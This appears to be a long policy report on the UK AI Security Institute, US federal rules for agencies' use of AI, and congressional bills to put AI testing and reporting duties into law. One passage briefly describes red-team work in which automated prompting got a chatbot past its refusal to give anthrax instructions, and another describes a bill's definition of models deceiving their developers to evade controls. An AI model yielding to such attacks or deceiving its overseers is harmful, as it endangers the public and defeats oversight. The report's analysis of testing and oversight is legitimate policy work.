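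Fears of an exodus have not clearly come true. At the end of September the institute did lose its full-time chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had helped to build it and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. But the government attributed her departure to personal circumstances, and she stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October Narayan said the institute still had over a hundred technical experts. In a small sign of the upheaval, the institute's website at the end of November still described it as part of a department that Burnham had abolished four months earlier.

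For most of those months Burnham showed little interest in the institute's subject. That changed in late November, after a cyberattack shut down services at the Department for Work and Pensions and the institute's two directors wrote to him. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that AI systems able to improve themselves without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

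Burnham read out their conclusion to a committee of MPs on 30 November and had the letter published the same day. He said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it reflected badly on Burnham that he took the matter seriously only after an attack and a letter.

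This is the influence that optimists hoped the US institute would gain by moving closer to the White House, and in the UK the letter was also published. But Burnham asked for it to be published, and it supported a policy he was about to announce. A finding that embarrassed ministers, for instance about a model the government had just bought, would be a better test of the institute's independence. There is no public example of such a finding so far, and no public evidence that ministers have suppressed one.

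### Money, staff and access to models

The institute's funding has grown under both parties. According to The Indian Express, the government has backed it with £360 million, or about $480 million, while the US institute was due to get about $10 million in 2026. The British figure must cover several years, so the gap in annual spending is smaller than 48-fold.

Published comparisons put the UK's funding at about six times that of the US in one account and about eight times in another. The two are consistent if the American figures differ:

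- Eight times the US institute's regular $10 million is $80 million.
- Six times the $15 million it has in 2026 with its federal loan is $90 million.

Both imply a UK budget of $80–90 million a year, or £60–68 million at the exchange rate The Indian Express used. At that level of spending, £360 million would last five to six years. The ratio of six is closer to what the two bodies could spend in 2026, but the ratio of eight better reflects what each government has committed, since the American loan runs for only two years.

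The gap is likely to widen. In the 2026 Budget the chancellor, John Healey, announced an extra £120 million for the institute, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The sum equals nearly two years of the institute's spending at the present rate, so its effect depends on how many years it has to cover. Healey also announced £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit could complement the institute or compete with it for the same scarce staff.

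The British institute also has more staff than the American one. The Indian Express counted about 100 employees in spring 2026, including former weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers. Narayan later gave a figure of over a hundred, but only for technical experts, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

With these people, the institute can run attacks that take time and skill. In one test The Indian Express described, four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the companies so they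 can fix them.

For most of 2026, the institute had good access to models for a body that can't demand it. It was the only government organisation outside the US to get Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another Lords debate, a minister claimed that the institute had run more than 30 tests of frontier models in a couple of months, covering dangers such as self-replication and deception, but did not say how many models it had tested (transcript in Westminster Brief).

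Two episodes in 2026 showed how fragile this access is. In June, the US licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as written, also covered British government testers. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the Commons. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its release. Neither answer, as LBC reported it, addressed whether Anthropic had withheld the model.

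By mid-October the institute again had early access to major US models, according to ITPro. If Anthropic did withhold a model, the gap was short, but even one missing model makes it harder for the institute to track how behaviour changes between releases. The statutory code that Kyle proposed in 2024 would have given the institute at least the company's own test results.

| Measure | UK, July 2024 | UK, spring 2025 | UK, December 2026 | US, December 2026 |
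|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Intact | Intact, renamed | Intact, moved to the Cabinet Office | Intact, renamed twice |
| Legal duty | None | None, bill delayed | None in force, powers proposed in a cyber bill | None |
| Function | Tests, research and shared information | Crime and defence work added, bias dropped | Tests continue, with an interruption reported in September | Tests continue in private |
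| Capacity | £100 million taskforce money, with more promised | Same chair, funding kept | About £60–68 million a year, over 100 experts, £120 million more announced | $10–15 million a year, no permanent director |
| Independence | Publishes, without legal protection | Publishes, without legal protection | Still publishes, but sits closer to the prime minister | Mostly lost |

### Why the institute kept its money and its work

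Legal form can't explain the institute's survival, so that leaves politics, and there are three plausible explanations.

One is that both main parties supported it. The Conservatives founded it, Labour criticised it only for lacking power, and the people running it did not change with the government. Hogarth has chaired it under Sunak, Starmer and Burnham, and Henry de Zoete, one of the directors who wrote to Burnham, had been Sunak's AI adviser. MPs from both parties have also backed stronger AI laws together. In May 2026 Labour MPs John McDonnell and Dawn Butler and Conservatives George Freeman and Desmond Swayne supported an amendment to let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

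Cross-party support largely explains why Labour kept the institute in 2024, but not why the institute flourished afterwards. The US institute also had support from both parties, which probably helped it through 2025, but its reports still stopped in 2026. In the UK, agreement between the parties did not produce the promised bill either. The UK institute has also never faced a hostile government, since Sunak, Starmer and Burnham all wanted a body of this kind. It has therefore not been tested by a change of government like the one in the US in January 2025.

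The institute's links with the security services are a better explanation for the money. They date from the taskforce and grew after the renaming, when the institute began working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence laboratory. Healey presented his £120 million as part of the government's first duty, to safeguard national security, and such spending is easier to defend when budgets are tight. Ministers also changed the institute's remit to favour security, expanding that work and dropping bias.

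However, the renaming came seven months after the election, so it can't have saved the institute in 2024. Security links can also harm a testing body. In the US, the growing importance of cyber risks led White House officials to take control of the US institute's findings. The UK institute may have kept its independence partly because it has little power. The most capable general-purpose models come mainly from American companies, and a British assessment doesn't decide whether a company may launch a product, so fewer powerful people in London have a reason to control what the institute publishes.

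The third explanation is that nobody has seriously campaigned to abolish the institute. AI Now wanted a different institute and Smith objected to new powers for ministers, but neither called for closure. The institute places little burden on companies, issues no licences and finds faults that they would rather hear about from a friendly government than from an attacker. Regulators also have no reason to see it as a rival, since Narayan told a parliamentary committee that it "complements the regulatory regimes we have", for example by sharing its knowledge of models with the communications regulator Ofcom, according to UK Parliament.

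This explanation best fits the contrast with the US. Within weeks of a change of government, the American institute faced a mass dismissal memo, a cost-cutting team and politicians who associated "AI safety" with censorship. Kyle may have prevented similar complaints about censorship in Britain by dropping bias and free speech from the institute's work in February 2025. But having no enemies is weak protection, because it lasts only while the institute poses no threat to companies. Smith published an attack on the October amendment five days after ministers tabled it, objecting to powers that no official had yet used.

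## Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI

When power changed hands, the rules for US agencies' own use of AI were partly backed by statute, unlike the US and UK institutes. Two laws, from 2020 and 2022, require OMB, the White House budget office, to guide agencies on AI and to make them publish what they use it for. Biden's officials added many more rules on their own authority. Trump's officials then rewrote all the rules at once, so we can check whether the provisions with statutory backing fared better.

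OMB kept everything Congress had clearly ordered, but also several rules Congress had never mentioned, including the requirement for chief AI officers. The comparison is imperfect because these rules bind agencies rather than AI developers, and some date from Trump's first term.

### What the two statutes require

Trump signed the *AI in Government Act of 2020* on 27 December 2020 as part of a large spending law. It gave OMB 270 days to send agencies a memorandum that would:

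- inform their policies on buying and using AI, and identify the responsibilities of the officials in charge;
- recommend ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties, civil rights and security;
- identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects;
- provide a template for agencies' plans.

Each agency then had 180 days to publish a plan for following the memorandum, or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB must update the memorandum at least every two years for a further ten years.

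The memorandum was due in September 2021. OMB issued it in March 2024, 30 months late, and the Act has no penalty for lateness. Because the ten years of updates run from the first memorandum, the delay means agencies have to publish plans until 2036 instead of 2033.

Biden signed the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* on 23 December 2022 as part of that year's defence bill. The Act requires OMB to make each agency keep an inventory of its current and planned uses of AI, share it with other agencies and publish it as far as law and policy allow. OMB must also develop a way to ensure that AI contracts follow its guidance and protect privacy, civil rights and government data. The Defense Department does not have to keep an inventory, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the whole Act.

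The duty on contracts expires on 23 December 2027, and the duty on inventories expires about two months later. An earlier Senate version of the bill would have required inventories for ten years, but Congress enacted five. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the inventories could lose their statutory protection without a change of president.

Most of the detailed rules that agencies follow have no explicit basis in either Act. The 2022 Act requires a plan for managing risks in four pilot projects, but neither Act requires agencies to appoint chief AI officers, adopt safeguards for risky uses in general, or stop uses that fail.

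### How Biden treated Trump's order of 2020

Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020, seven weeks before he left office. The order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), set principles for agencies' use of AI outside defence and national security, and required agencies to list their uses. Biden revoked many of Trump's other orders, but his administration carried this one out.

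Agencies began publishing their first inventories in June 2022, according to Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*. That December, Congress made the inventories a legal requirement and told OMB to consider the principles in Trump's order when drafting its guidance. By October 2023, OMB had listed more than 700 uses on a single website, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, which holds the last inventory of Biden's term, cites Trump's order alongside the 2022 Act and Biden's memorandum.

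GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined 20 agencies' inventories of their AI uses for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Some left out required details, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

The order survived for two years before Congress backed its inventories with a statute, because the parties agreed on the subject. Biden's officials wanted much the same thing from the order as Trump's had. By contrast, four presidents in turn signed or reversed the order on union notices.

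### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

Biden's OMB director, Shalanda Young, issued the document known as M-24-10 in March 2024. She based *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) on both statutes and on Biden's AI order. OMB had published a draft and received 208 written comments, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

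The memorandum stayed in force when Trump revoked Biden's order. Three days later he directed OMB to revise it to fit his own policy, as Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) explains. Ten weeks after that, on 3 April 2025, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. The 2020 Act expressly requires a public draft only for the first memorandum, so replacing it could be much quicker than writing it.

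| Provision | M-24-10 (Biden, March 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, April 2025) | Result | Does statute require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency plans | Every two years until 2036 | Same | Kept | Yes |
| Public inventories | Yearly, plus totals for uses left off the lists | Yearly, without those totals | Kept, slightly narrowed | Yes, until early 2028 |
| Chief AI officers | One per agency, at grade 15 or above in smaller agencies | One per agency, at grade 14 or above in smaller agencies | Kept | No |
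| Risky uses | Two categories: "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | One category: "high-impact" | Merged and narrowed | No |
| Minimum safeguards | Nine for all risky uses, six more for those affecting rights | Seven | Narrowed | Not as binding rules |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision, and a way to opt out | Required for uses affecting rights, with exceptions | Absent | Dropped | No |
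| Waivers | Chief AI officer may grant them, with written reasons | Same | Kept | No |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 | Reset | No |
| Duty to stop failing uses | Yes | Yes, except for limited pilots | Kept, slightly narrowed | Not expressly |

The officers kept their seats on agency boards and most of their duties, but their purpose changed. Young's memorandum gave them primary responsibility for managing risk as well as promoting AI. M-25-21 keeps the work on risk but first describes them as people who "champion their agency's AI goals". Both memoranda let an agency give the title to an official who already has another job.

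The single category of high-impact AI covers most of what the two older categories did. It includes any AI output that serves as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI uses in 15 listed areas are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, policing, immigration and public benefits. The definition no longer includes damage to the climate or environment, which counted under M-24-10.

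Agencies can also remove a use from the category more easily than before. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a use on the presumed list was not actually risky. The officer had to base the decision on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision only if it asks.

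The loss of safeguards would matter most to people who receive an unfavorable decision. Suppose an agency that uses a model to help decide who qualifies for housing aid wrongly rejects a family. Under M-24-10, the agency had to check whether the model performed worse for some demographic groups. It also had to tell the family that AI had contributed to the refusal, offer a human review and, where practicable, let applicants choose a human decision from the start. Under M-25-21, the agency must still test the model, monitor it and offer an appeal when appropriate. But it no longer has to tell the family that it used a model, and a family that doesn't know this has less reason to challenge the result.

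Discrimination is also where OMB came closest to dropping something Congress had asked for. The 2020 Act calls for best practices on finding and reducing bias. M-25-21 replaces Young's detailed instructions with a requirement that agencies describe any data about protected groups and plan for harms "such as unlawful discrimination". That probably satisfies the Act, because Congress did not specify how detailed the best practices had to be.

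M-24-10 required agencies to have its safeguards in place by 1 December 2024, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year. OMB rescinded the memorandum on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies another year to put new safeguards in place. A risky system that should have met the standard in December 2024 could therefore run until April 2026 without meeting it.

### The procurement memoranda

OMB replaced Biden's memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, on the same day. In it, OMB (2024) had told agencies to update their purchasing policies, involve staff from different specialties and take steps to prevent "vendor lock-in", in which an agency can't easily leave a supplier. Both the 2022 Act and Biden's order had called for such a document.

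OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, cites the same subsection of the Act and keeps the emphasis on bringing different specialists into a purchase. Its main addition is a strong preference for American-made AI, according to National Law Review. The general memorandum, M-25-21, also dropped M-24-10's advice to check how suppliers had collected data for face recognition, demand test results for generative AI and consider energy use. It kept the advice on data, performance and competition between suppliers.

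OMB kept the procurement guidance, which Congress requires, but changed its contents. Neither memorandum guarantees that agencies buy AI well. In April 2026, GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* still recommended that they record what they had learned from earlier purchases.

### How much of this the statutes explain

Every provision with a clear statutory basis survived: the guidance, the agencies' plans, the inventories and the rules on contracts. Of the provisions without one, OMB dropped some outright and kept some almost word for word.

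Statute set a minimum, but it can't fully explain why OMB kept requirements beyond it. OMB describes its requirements for AI leadership as "consistent with" the two Acts, which is weaker than saying the Acts require them. The chief AI officers probably lasted because they were useful to an administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. Trump's 2020 order had already directed agencies to name officials to carry out its principles, and by 2025 the officers were in place.

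The duty to stop failing uses is harder to explain this way, since it slows adoption. The statutes may have protected it indirectly. They required OMB to have a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, so its staff had an existing text to edit, and editing tends to preserve whatever nobody objects to. The compute-reporting duty had no such protection, because no law required the Commerce Department to replace it. This is a guess about how officials worked, but it fits the number of passages the two memoranda share.

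The rules may instead have survived because the parties agreed on them. The administration presented its memoranda as a break with the past, and in a White House (2025) announcement the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy". But Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the memoranda as largely a continuation and traces the approach back to Trump's first term. The Federation of American Scientists found similar elements in the Biden and Trump versions but described the new one as more flexible and more dependent on each agency's choices. If agreement was the main reason for the continuity, much of M-24-10 would have survived without any statute, as Trump's 2020 order did under Biden.

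The safeguards remain the least secure part of these rules. The PREPARED for AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have written into statute limits on agencies' purchases of AI for high-risk uses, but Congress did not pass it. A future OMB director can weaken the seven remaining safeguards or restore the old fifteen without approval from outside the executive branch.

### What agencies have done since 2025

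The inventories have continued. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB considered it impracticable to list every use of common commercial software, but concluded that "to fulfill statutory obligations" agencies could not leave such uses out altogether. It let them report 20 common kinds of use in bulk, such as drafting documents and sorting email, unless a use was high-impact. Agencies had to publish their lists by 28 January 2026, and OMB told them not to withhold a use to avoid embarrassment.

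The General Services Administration published its AI inventory late. The Small Business Administration published its first in March 2026, more than three years after Congress made inventories compulsory, although it had used AI since at least 2021. GAO reported that the agency's officials could not determine why they had never published one, citing missing documents and staff turnover. According to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, the agency had listed 21 uses internally in 2024, but by March 2025 it had retired or paused some of them and had never deployed the rest.

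The lapse began under Biden and continued under Trump, so the change of government did not cause it, though the turnover in early 2025 is unlikely to have helped. GAO recommended that the agency write proper procedures, and the agency agreed, but the Act has no penalty for an agency that ignores it.

Compliance with the safeguards is harder to judge. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the deadline of 3 April 2026 and checked their published inventories. The agencies' answers did not always match their inventories.

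| Agency | What officials told FedScoop | What the agency's inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All safeguards in place, any failing use paused or stopped | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use has proper safeguards | Monitoring still in development, independent review not finished |
| Veterans Affairs | Requirements met | Answers on safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to development |
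| State | No uses decommissioned | One high-impact use retired, no appeal process listed for two others |
| General Services Administration | No use stopped for failing the requirements | No risk levels given |

The four uses that Veterans Affairs withdrew are the best sign that the duty to stop has some effect, assuming staff did stop using them. Other agencies reclassified uses. This may be correct in a given case, but it also removes the need for safeguards, so an agency that labels no uses high-impact does not have to show that it has any.

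Even a complete inventory gives the public little information about whether a safeguard works. Agencies answer only one of the nine safeguard questions on OMB's form in their own words. An official can select an option to confirm that testing took place without publishing the results. GAO found in February 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security's latest inventory contained the required information, but the entries give little detail on how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

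The public knows even less about military uses, because Congress exempted the Defense Department from the inventories. In October 2026, GAO found that the department had reported 378 uses internally as of that February. GAO recommended that the department clarify roles in its oversight of responsible AI and address its staffing needs, and suggested that Congress consider ordering it to carry out earlier recommendations.

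The inventories are also an imperfect record of change over time. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, 70% more than for 2024, according to FedScoop. Growth had begun before the change of president. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 571 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. But FedScoop has warned that some yearly changes come purely from better reporting. The statute kept the inventories going but did not specify what agencies had to count, and OMB has merged the two risk categories and allowed bulk reporting. Readers therefore cannot safely compare the number of risky uses in Biden's last inventory with the number in Trump's first.

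## Bills to write the US institute and reporting duties into federal law

Congress wrote agencies' AI inventories into law in 2022. By December 2026 it had not done the same for the US institute, although members of both parties had sponsored bills to do so. Part of the reason was ordinary delay, since the Senate's 2024 bill expired with that Congress. The larger obstacle in 2026 was that the House sponsors combined the institute's statute with the harder question of whether federal AI law should override state law.

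### The Senate's two attempts

A bill expires if it has not become law when a two-year Congress ends, and its supporters must then introduce it again. A Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024, but the bill expired in January 2025 without a vote of the full Senate. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced it in February 2026 as S. 3952.

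The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would require the director of NIST to establish the institute within 90 days, under its name at the time, CAISI. Its staff would work from public information and whatever companies volunteered, and would gain no enforcement power. The section that creates the institute doesn't mention a head, a budget or an expiry date, so officials could continue to decide who runs it and how much money it gets.

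Two smaller clauses would have mattered in 2026. One requires NIST to set up a consortium that includes universities and civil society and to consult it every quarter, which would restore the formal role these groups lost in 2025. Under the other, only the institute and the company concerned can see material that the company has marked confidential, so White House advisers would have had no right to it.

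### A House bill for the institute alone

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026 to write the institute into federal law. The bill came from the recommendations of a bipartisan House task force he co-led, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

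The Commerce secretary would have to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days and appoint its director within three months. The director would have to offer developers voluntary testing agreements, evaluate frontier models from the US and from adversary countries, and support research that benchmarks AI systems' capabilities and limitations over time. That research could produce a long-term record that helps people notice drift.

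Developers would not have to submit information. The government could not publish what they did submit without their consent, or use it to regulate the activity concerned. These limits might persuade a cautious company to cooperate, but if its own documents revealed a serious danger, officials might have to find other evidence before they could act.

The bill would expire five years after enactment. If Trump had signed it in December 2026, it would have lasted until December 2031, nearly three years into the next presidency. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no progress after the committee vote.

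### The draft that combined everything

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much broader proposal on 4 June, the 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would write the institute into law, make developers answerable to it, and stop states from regulating how developers build models.

Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The institute would license independent auditors to check these companies. The audits would take place at least every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). This would turn the institute from a voluntary tester into something closer to a regulator, although the Justice Department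 would bring any court cases.

The draft's section on the institute, its auditing duties and its limits on states would all expire after three years. If the draft had become law in December 2026, they would have ended in December 2029, less than a year after the next president took office, so a hostile administration could have let them lapse without acting.

The draft covered subjects handled by as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-September none had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said.

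### The FRONTIER Act

The safety duties went into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would create an under secretary of Commerce for AI security, whose office would receive reports and license auditors. The act's definitions and main duties don't mention the US institute. Those duties increase with a developer's size:

- **Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations** would have to publish a report on each new model by the time of release, including the results of any risk assessments. It would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.
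- **Large developers** would also have to publish a risk plan, register with the government, hire an outside auditor every year, and send officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, its revenue exceeded $50 million and it spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed organisation to assess their safeguards. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the company simultaneously.

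A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 under the Defense Production Act.

The Commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to state what would end the suspension and give detailed written reasons, which Anthropic said it did not receive in the Fable 5 case. But the threshold is a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and Fable's reported flaws might not have met it.

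The FRONTIER Act would not restore all the reporting that Biden's order required. Companies would register their identity, owners and contacts, but not their planned training runs or computing clusters. Officials would learn more about how developers manage risk than they did in 2024, but might get less warning of very large training runs.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952 | AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act, draft | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 |
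|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Institute inside NIST | Institute inside NIST | Institute set up by the Commerce secretary | New under secretary in the Commerce Department |
| Who appoints its head | Not specified in the section on the institute | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Money | No sum in the section on the institute | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | Fees to cover the cost of registration |
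| Duties on developers | None | None | Risk plans, incident reports, audits | Risk plans, incident reports, audits, registration |
| Expiry | No date in the section on the institute | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment | No date in the sections that set the duties |
| Last recorded step | Reintroduced, February 2026 | Approved by committee, June 2026 | Split into 11 bills | Sent to two House committees, July 2026 |

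### Authorised money is not yet money

A law that authorises $20 million a year for a programme allows Congress to spend that sum on it. The institute would receive nothing until Congress also passed an appropriation, the separate, usually annual law that releases money from the Treasury. Congress can appropriate less than the authorised sum, or nothing.

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million for the institute, twice its 2026 appropriation of up to $10 million. If appropriators repeated the 2026 figure, the institute would gain a basis in law but no more money. At the committee meeting, Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts hired under special pay rules. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, also supported more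 money.

The sums are small by federal standards. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for the departments and agencies it covers, including the Commerce Department. Obernolte's $100 million would be about 0.12 percent of that total.

The Great American AI Act draft would protect the institute better by letting it charge auditors and large developers fees and spend them "without further appropriation". Appropriators could then not leave it without money simply by doing nothing, though a director chosen by a hostile secretary could decline to set any fees. Relying on fees from the companies it oversees might also make the institute reluctant to offend them.

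### Would the bills have prevented the events of 2026?

All three bills for the institute would have made closing it unlawful while the statute was in force. Nobody tried to close it in 2026, however, and the bills would have offered much less protection against what did happen that year.

None of these bills would have protected Collin Burns, whom the White House removed after four days. H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act draft let the Commerce secretary appoint the director, but they set no fixed term and require no reason for dismissal. The same is true of the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act. An official who can appoint someone can normally also dismiss them, and a president can press the secretary to do so. The deadline for appointing a director runs only from enactment or the institute's establishment, so the post could still have stayed vacant after Chris Fall resigned.

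Congress could require a good reason for dismissing the institute's director. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a powerful regulator. The protection might be easier to defend for the head of a testing body with no power over companies. Requiring Senate confirmation would at least make replacing the director slower and more public.

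The halt to publication would probably have been lawful under H.R. 9363 too. The bill says the director "may" publish evaluations, so a director under pressure could choose not to. It also requires a yearly report to two congressional committees on new capabilities that affect national security, which would have given some members of Congress information that the public lacked. The Great American AI Act draft would require the institute to publish summaries of company audits, but not its own tests of models.

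The FRONTIER Act handles publication better because it would require developers themselves to post a redacted copy of each outside report on their websites within 30 days. White House officials could not stop publication by telling a government office to stay silent. The reports would still come from organisations that developers pay, and companies could remove trade secrets and security details.

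H.R. 9363 would not have stopped officials from moving three senior staff to the White House. The bill would require the institute to be inside NIST, but it sets no minimum number of staff. It would also give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These provisions might have given the institute a larger part in the June order on model testing.

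A clause requiring the institute to publish each evaluation within a set time, with narrow exceptions for security, would have protected better against the events of 2026 than most of the provisions in these bills. Outsiders could have pointed to a missed deadline and might have had grounds to sue.

### What an unwilling administration could still do

Parts of the FRONTIER Act could also go unenforced. Very large developers would need a licensed assessor only after the under secretary had licensed one with capacity for the work, and would then have up to a year to comply. If the under secretary never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin. The bill requires licensing rules within 180 days, so opponents of a delay could sue over a missed deadline, but a lawsuit takes time.

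The requirements for yearly audits and published risk plans would take effect a year after enactment, without any decision by an official. They are more likely to survive a change of administration because companies that ignored them would be breaking the law, even if the new administration had no interest in them.

The bill would also let state attorneys general sue developers, which would help if federal officials refused to. But the attorneys general would first have to opt in under federal regulations, and the bill says only that the under secretary "may" write those. If Congress changed "may" to "shall", an administration would find it harder to keep the states out.

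### The bargain over state law

The draft Great American AI Act would bar states from regulating how developers build models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still regulate how people use AI. Saxena reported that, according to Trahan's office, the ban would cover a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking, while frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become a federal matter.

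Under this bargain, developers accept binding federal duties and in return deal with one set of rules instead of many. Members who want preemption and members who want the duties each have little reason to pass the other side's part alone. H.R. 9363 imposes no duties and displaces no state law, so Congress could have passed it separately. But Obernolte said in September that the pieces could go into a single bill for a vote in December, which would make passage of H.R. 9363, a bill with unanimous committee support, depend on a contested one.

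The dispute is mostly about whether federal rules should be a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a state requires developers to report a dangerous incident within 24 hours, while federal law allows 72. Under a federal ceiling, developers would have 72 hours everywhere, whereas under a floor they would still have to report within 24 hours in that state and within 72 hours elsewhere.

Obernolte has favoured a ceiling for laws on model development. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the US fall behind China. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, also praised uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, so the position is not limited to one party.

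By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to set a floor, displacing only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would also add duties covering AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

Other opponents reject preemption more broadly. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, opposed limits on states' power to regulate AI development. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the states a "backstop" while Congress stalls. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

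A ceiling makes oversight depend on one government, though its supporters are right that dozens of different rules on training would be costly, especially if they conflicted. If a later administration declined to enforce the federal duties, states could not fill the gap with their own laws. The draft's timing made this worse, because developers would have had a year to publish their risk plans. In exchange for a three-year ban on state laws, the duty to follow a published plan could have lasted as little as two years.

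The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and a bill that satisfied Trahan's allies would be harder for Trump to sign.

### The year-end defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act nearly every year, so members try to attach bills to it that might not pass alone. The 2022 inventory law passed this way, which made the 2027 defence bill an obvious choice for passing the institute's statute.

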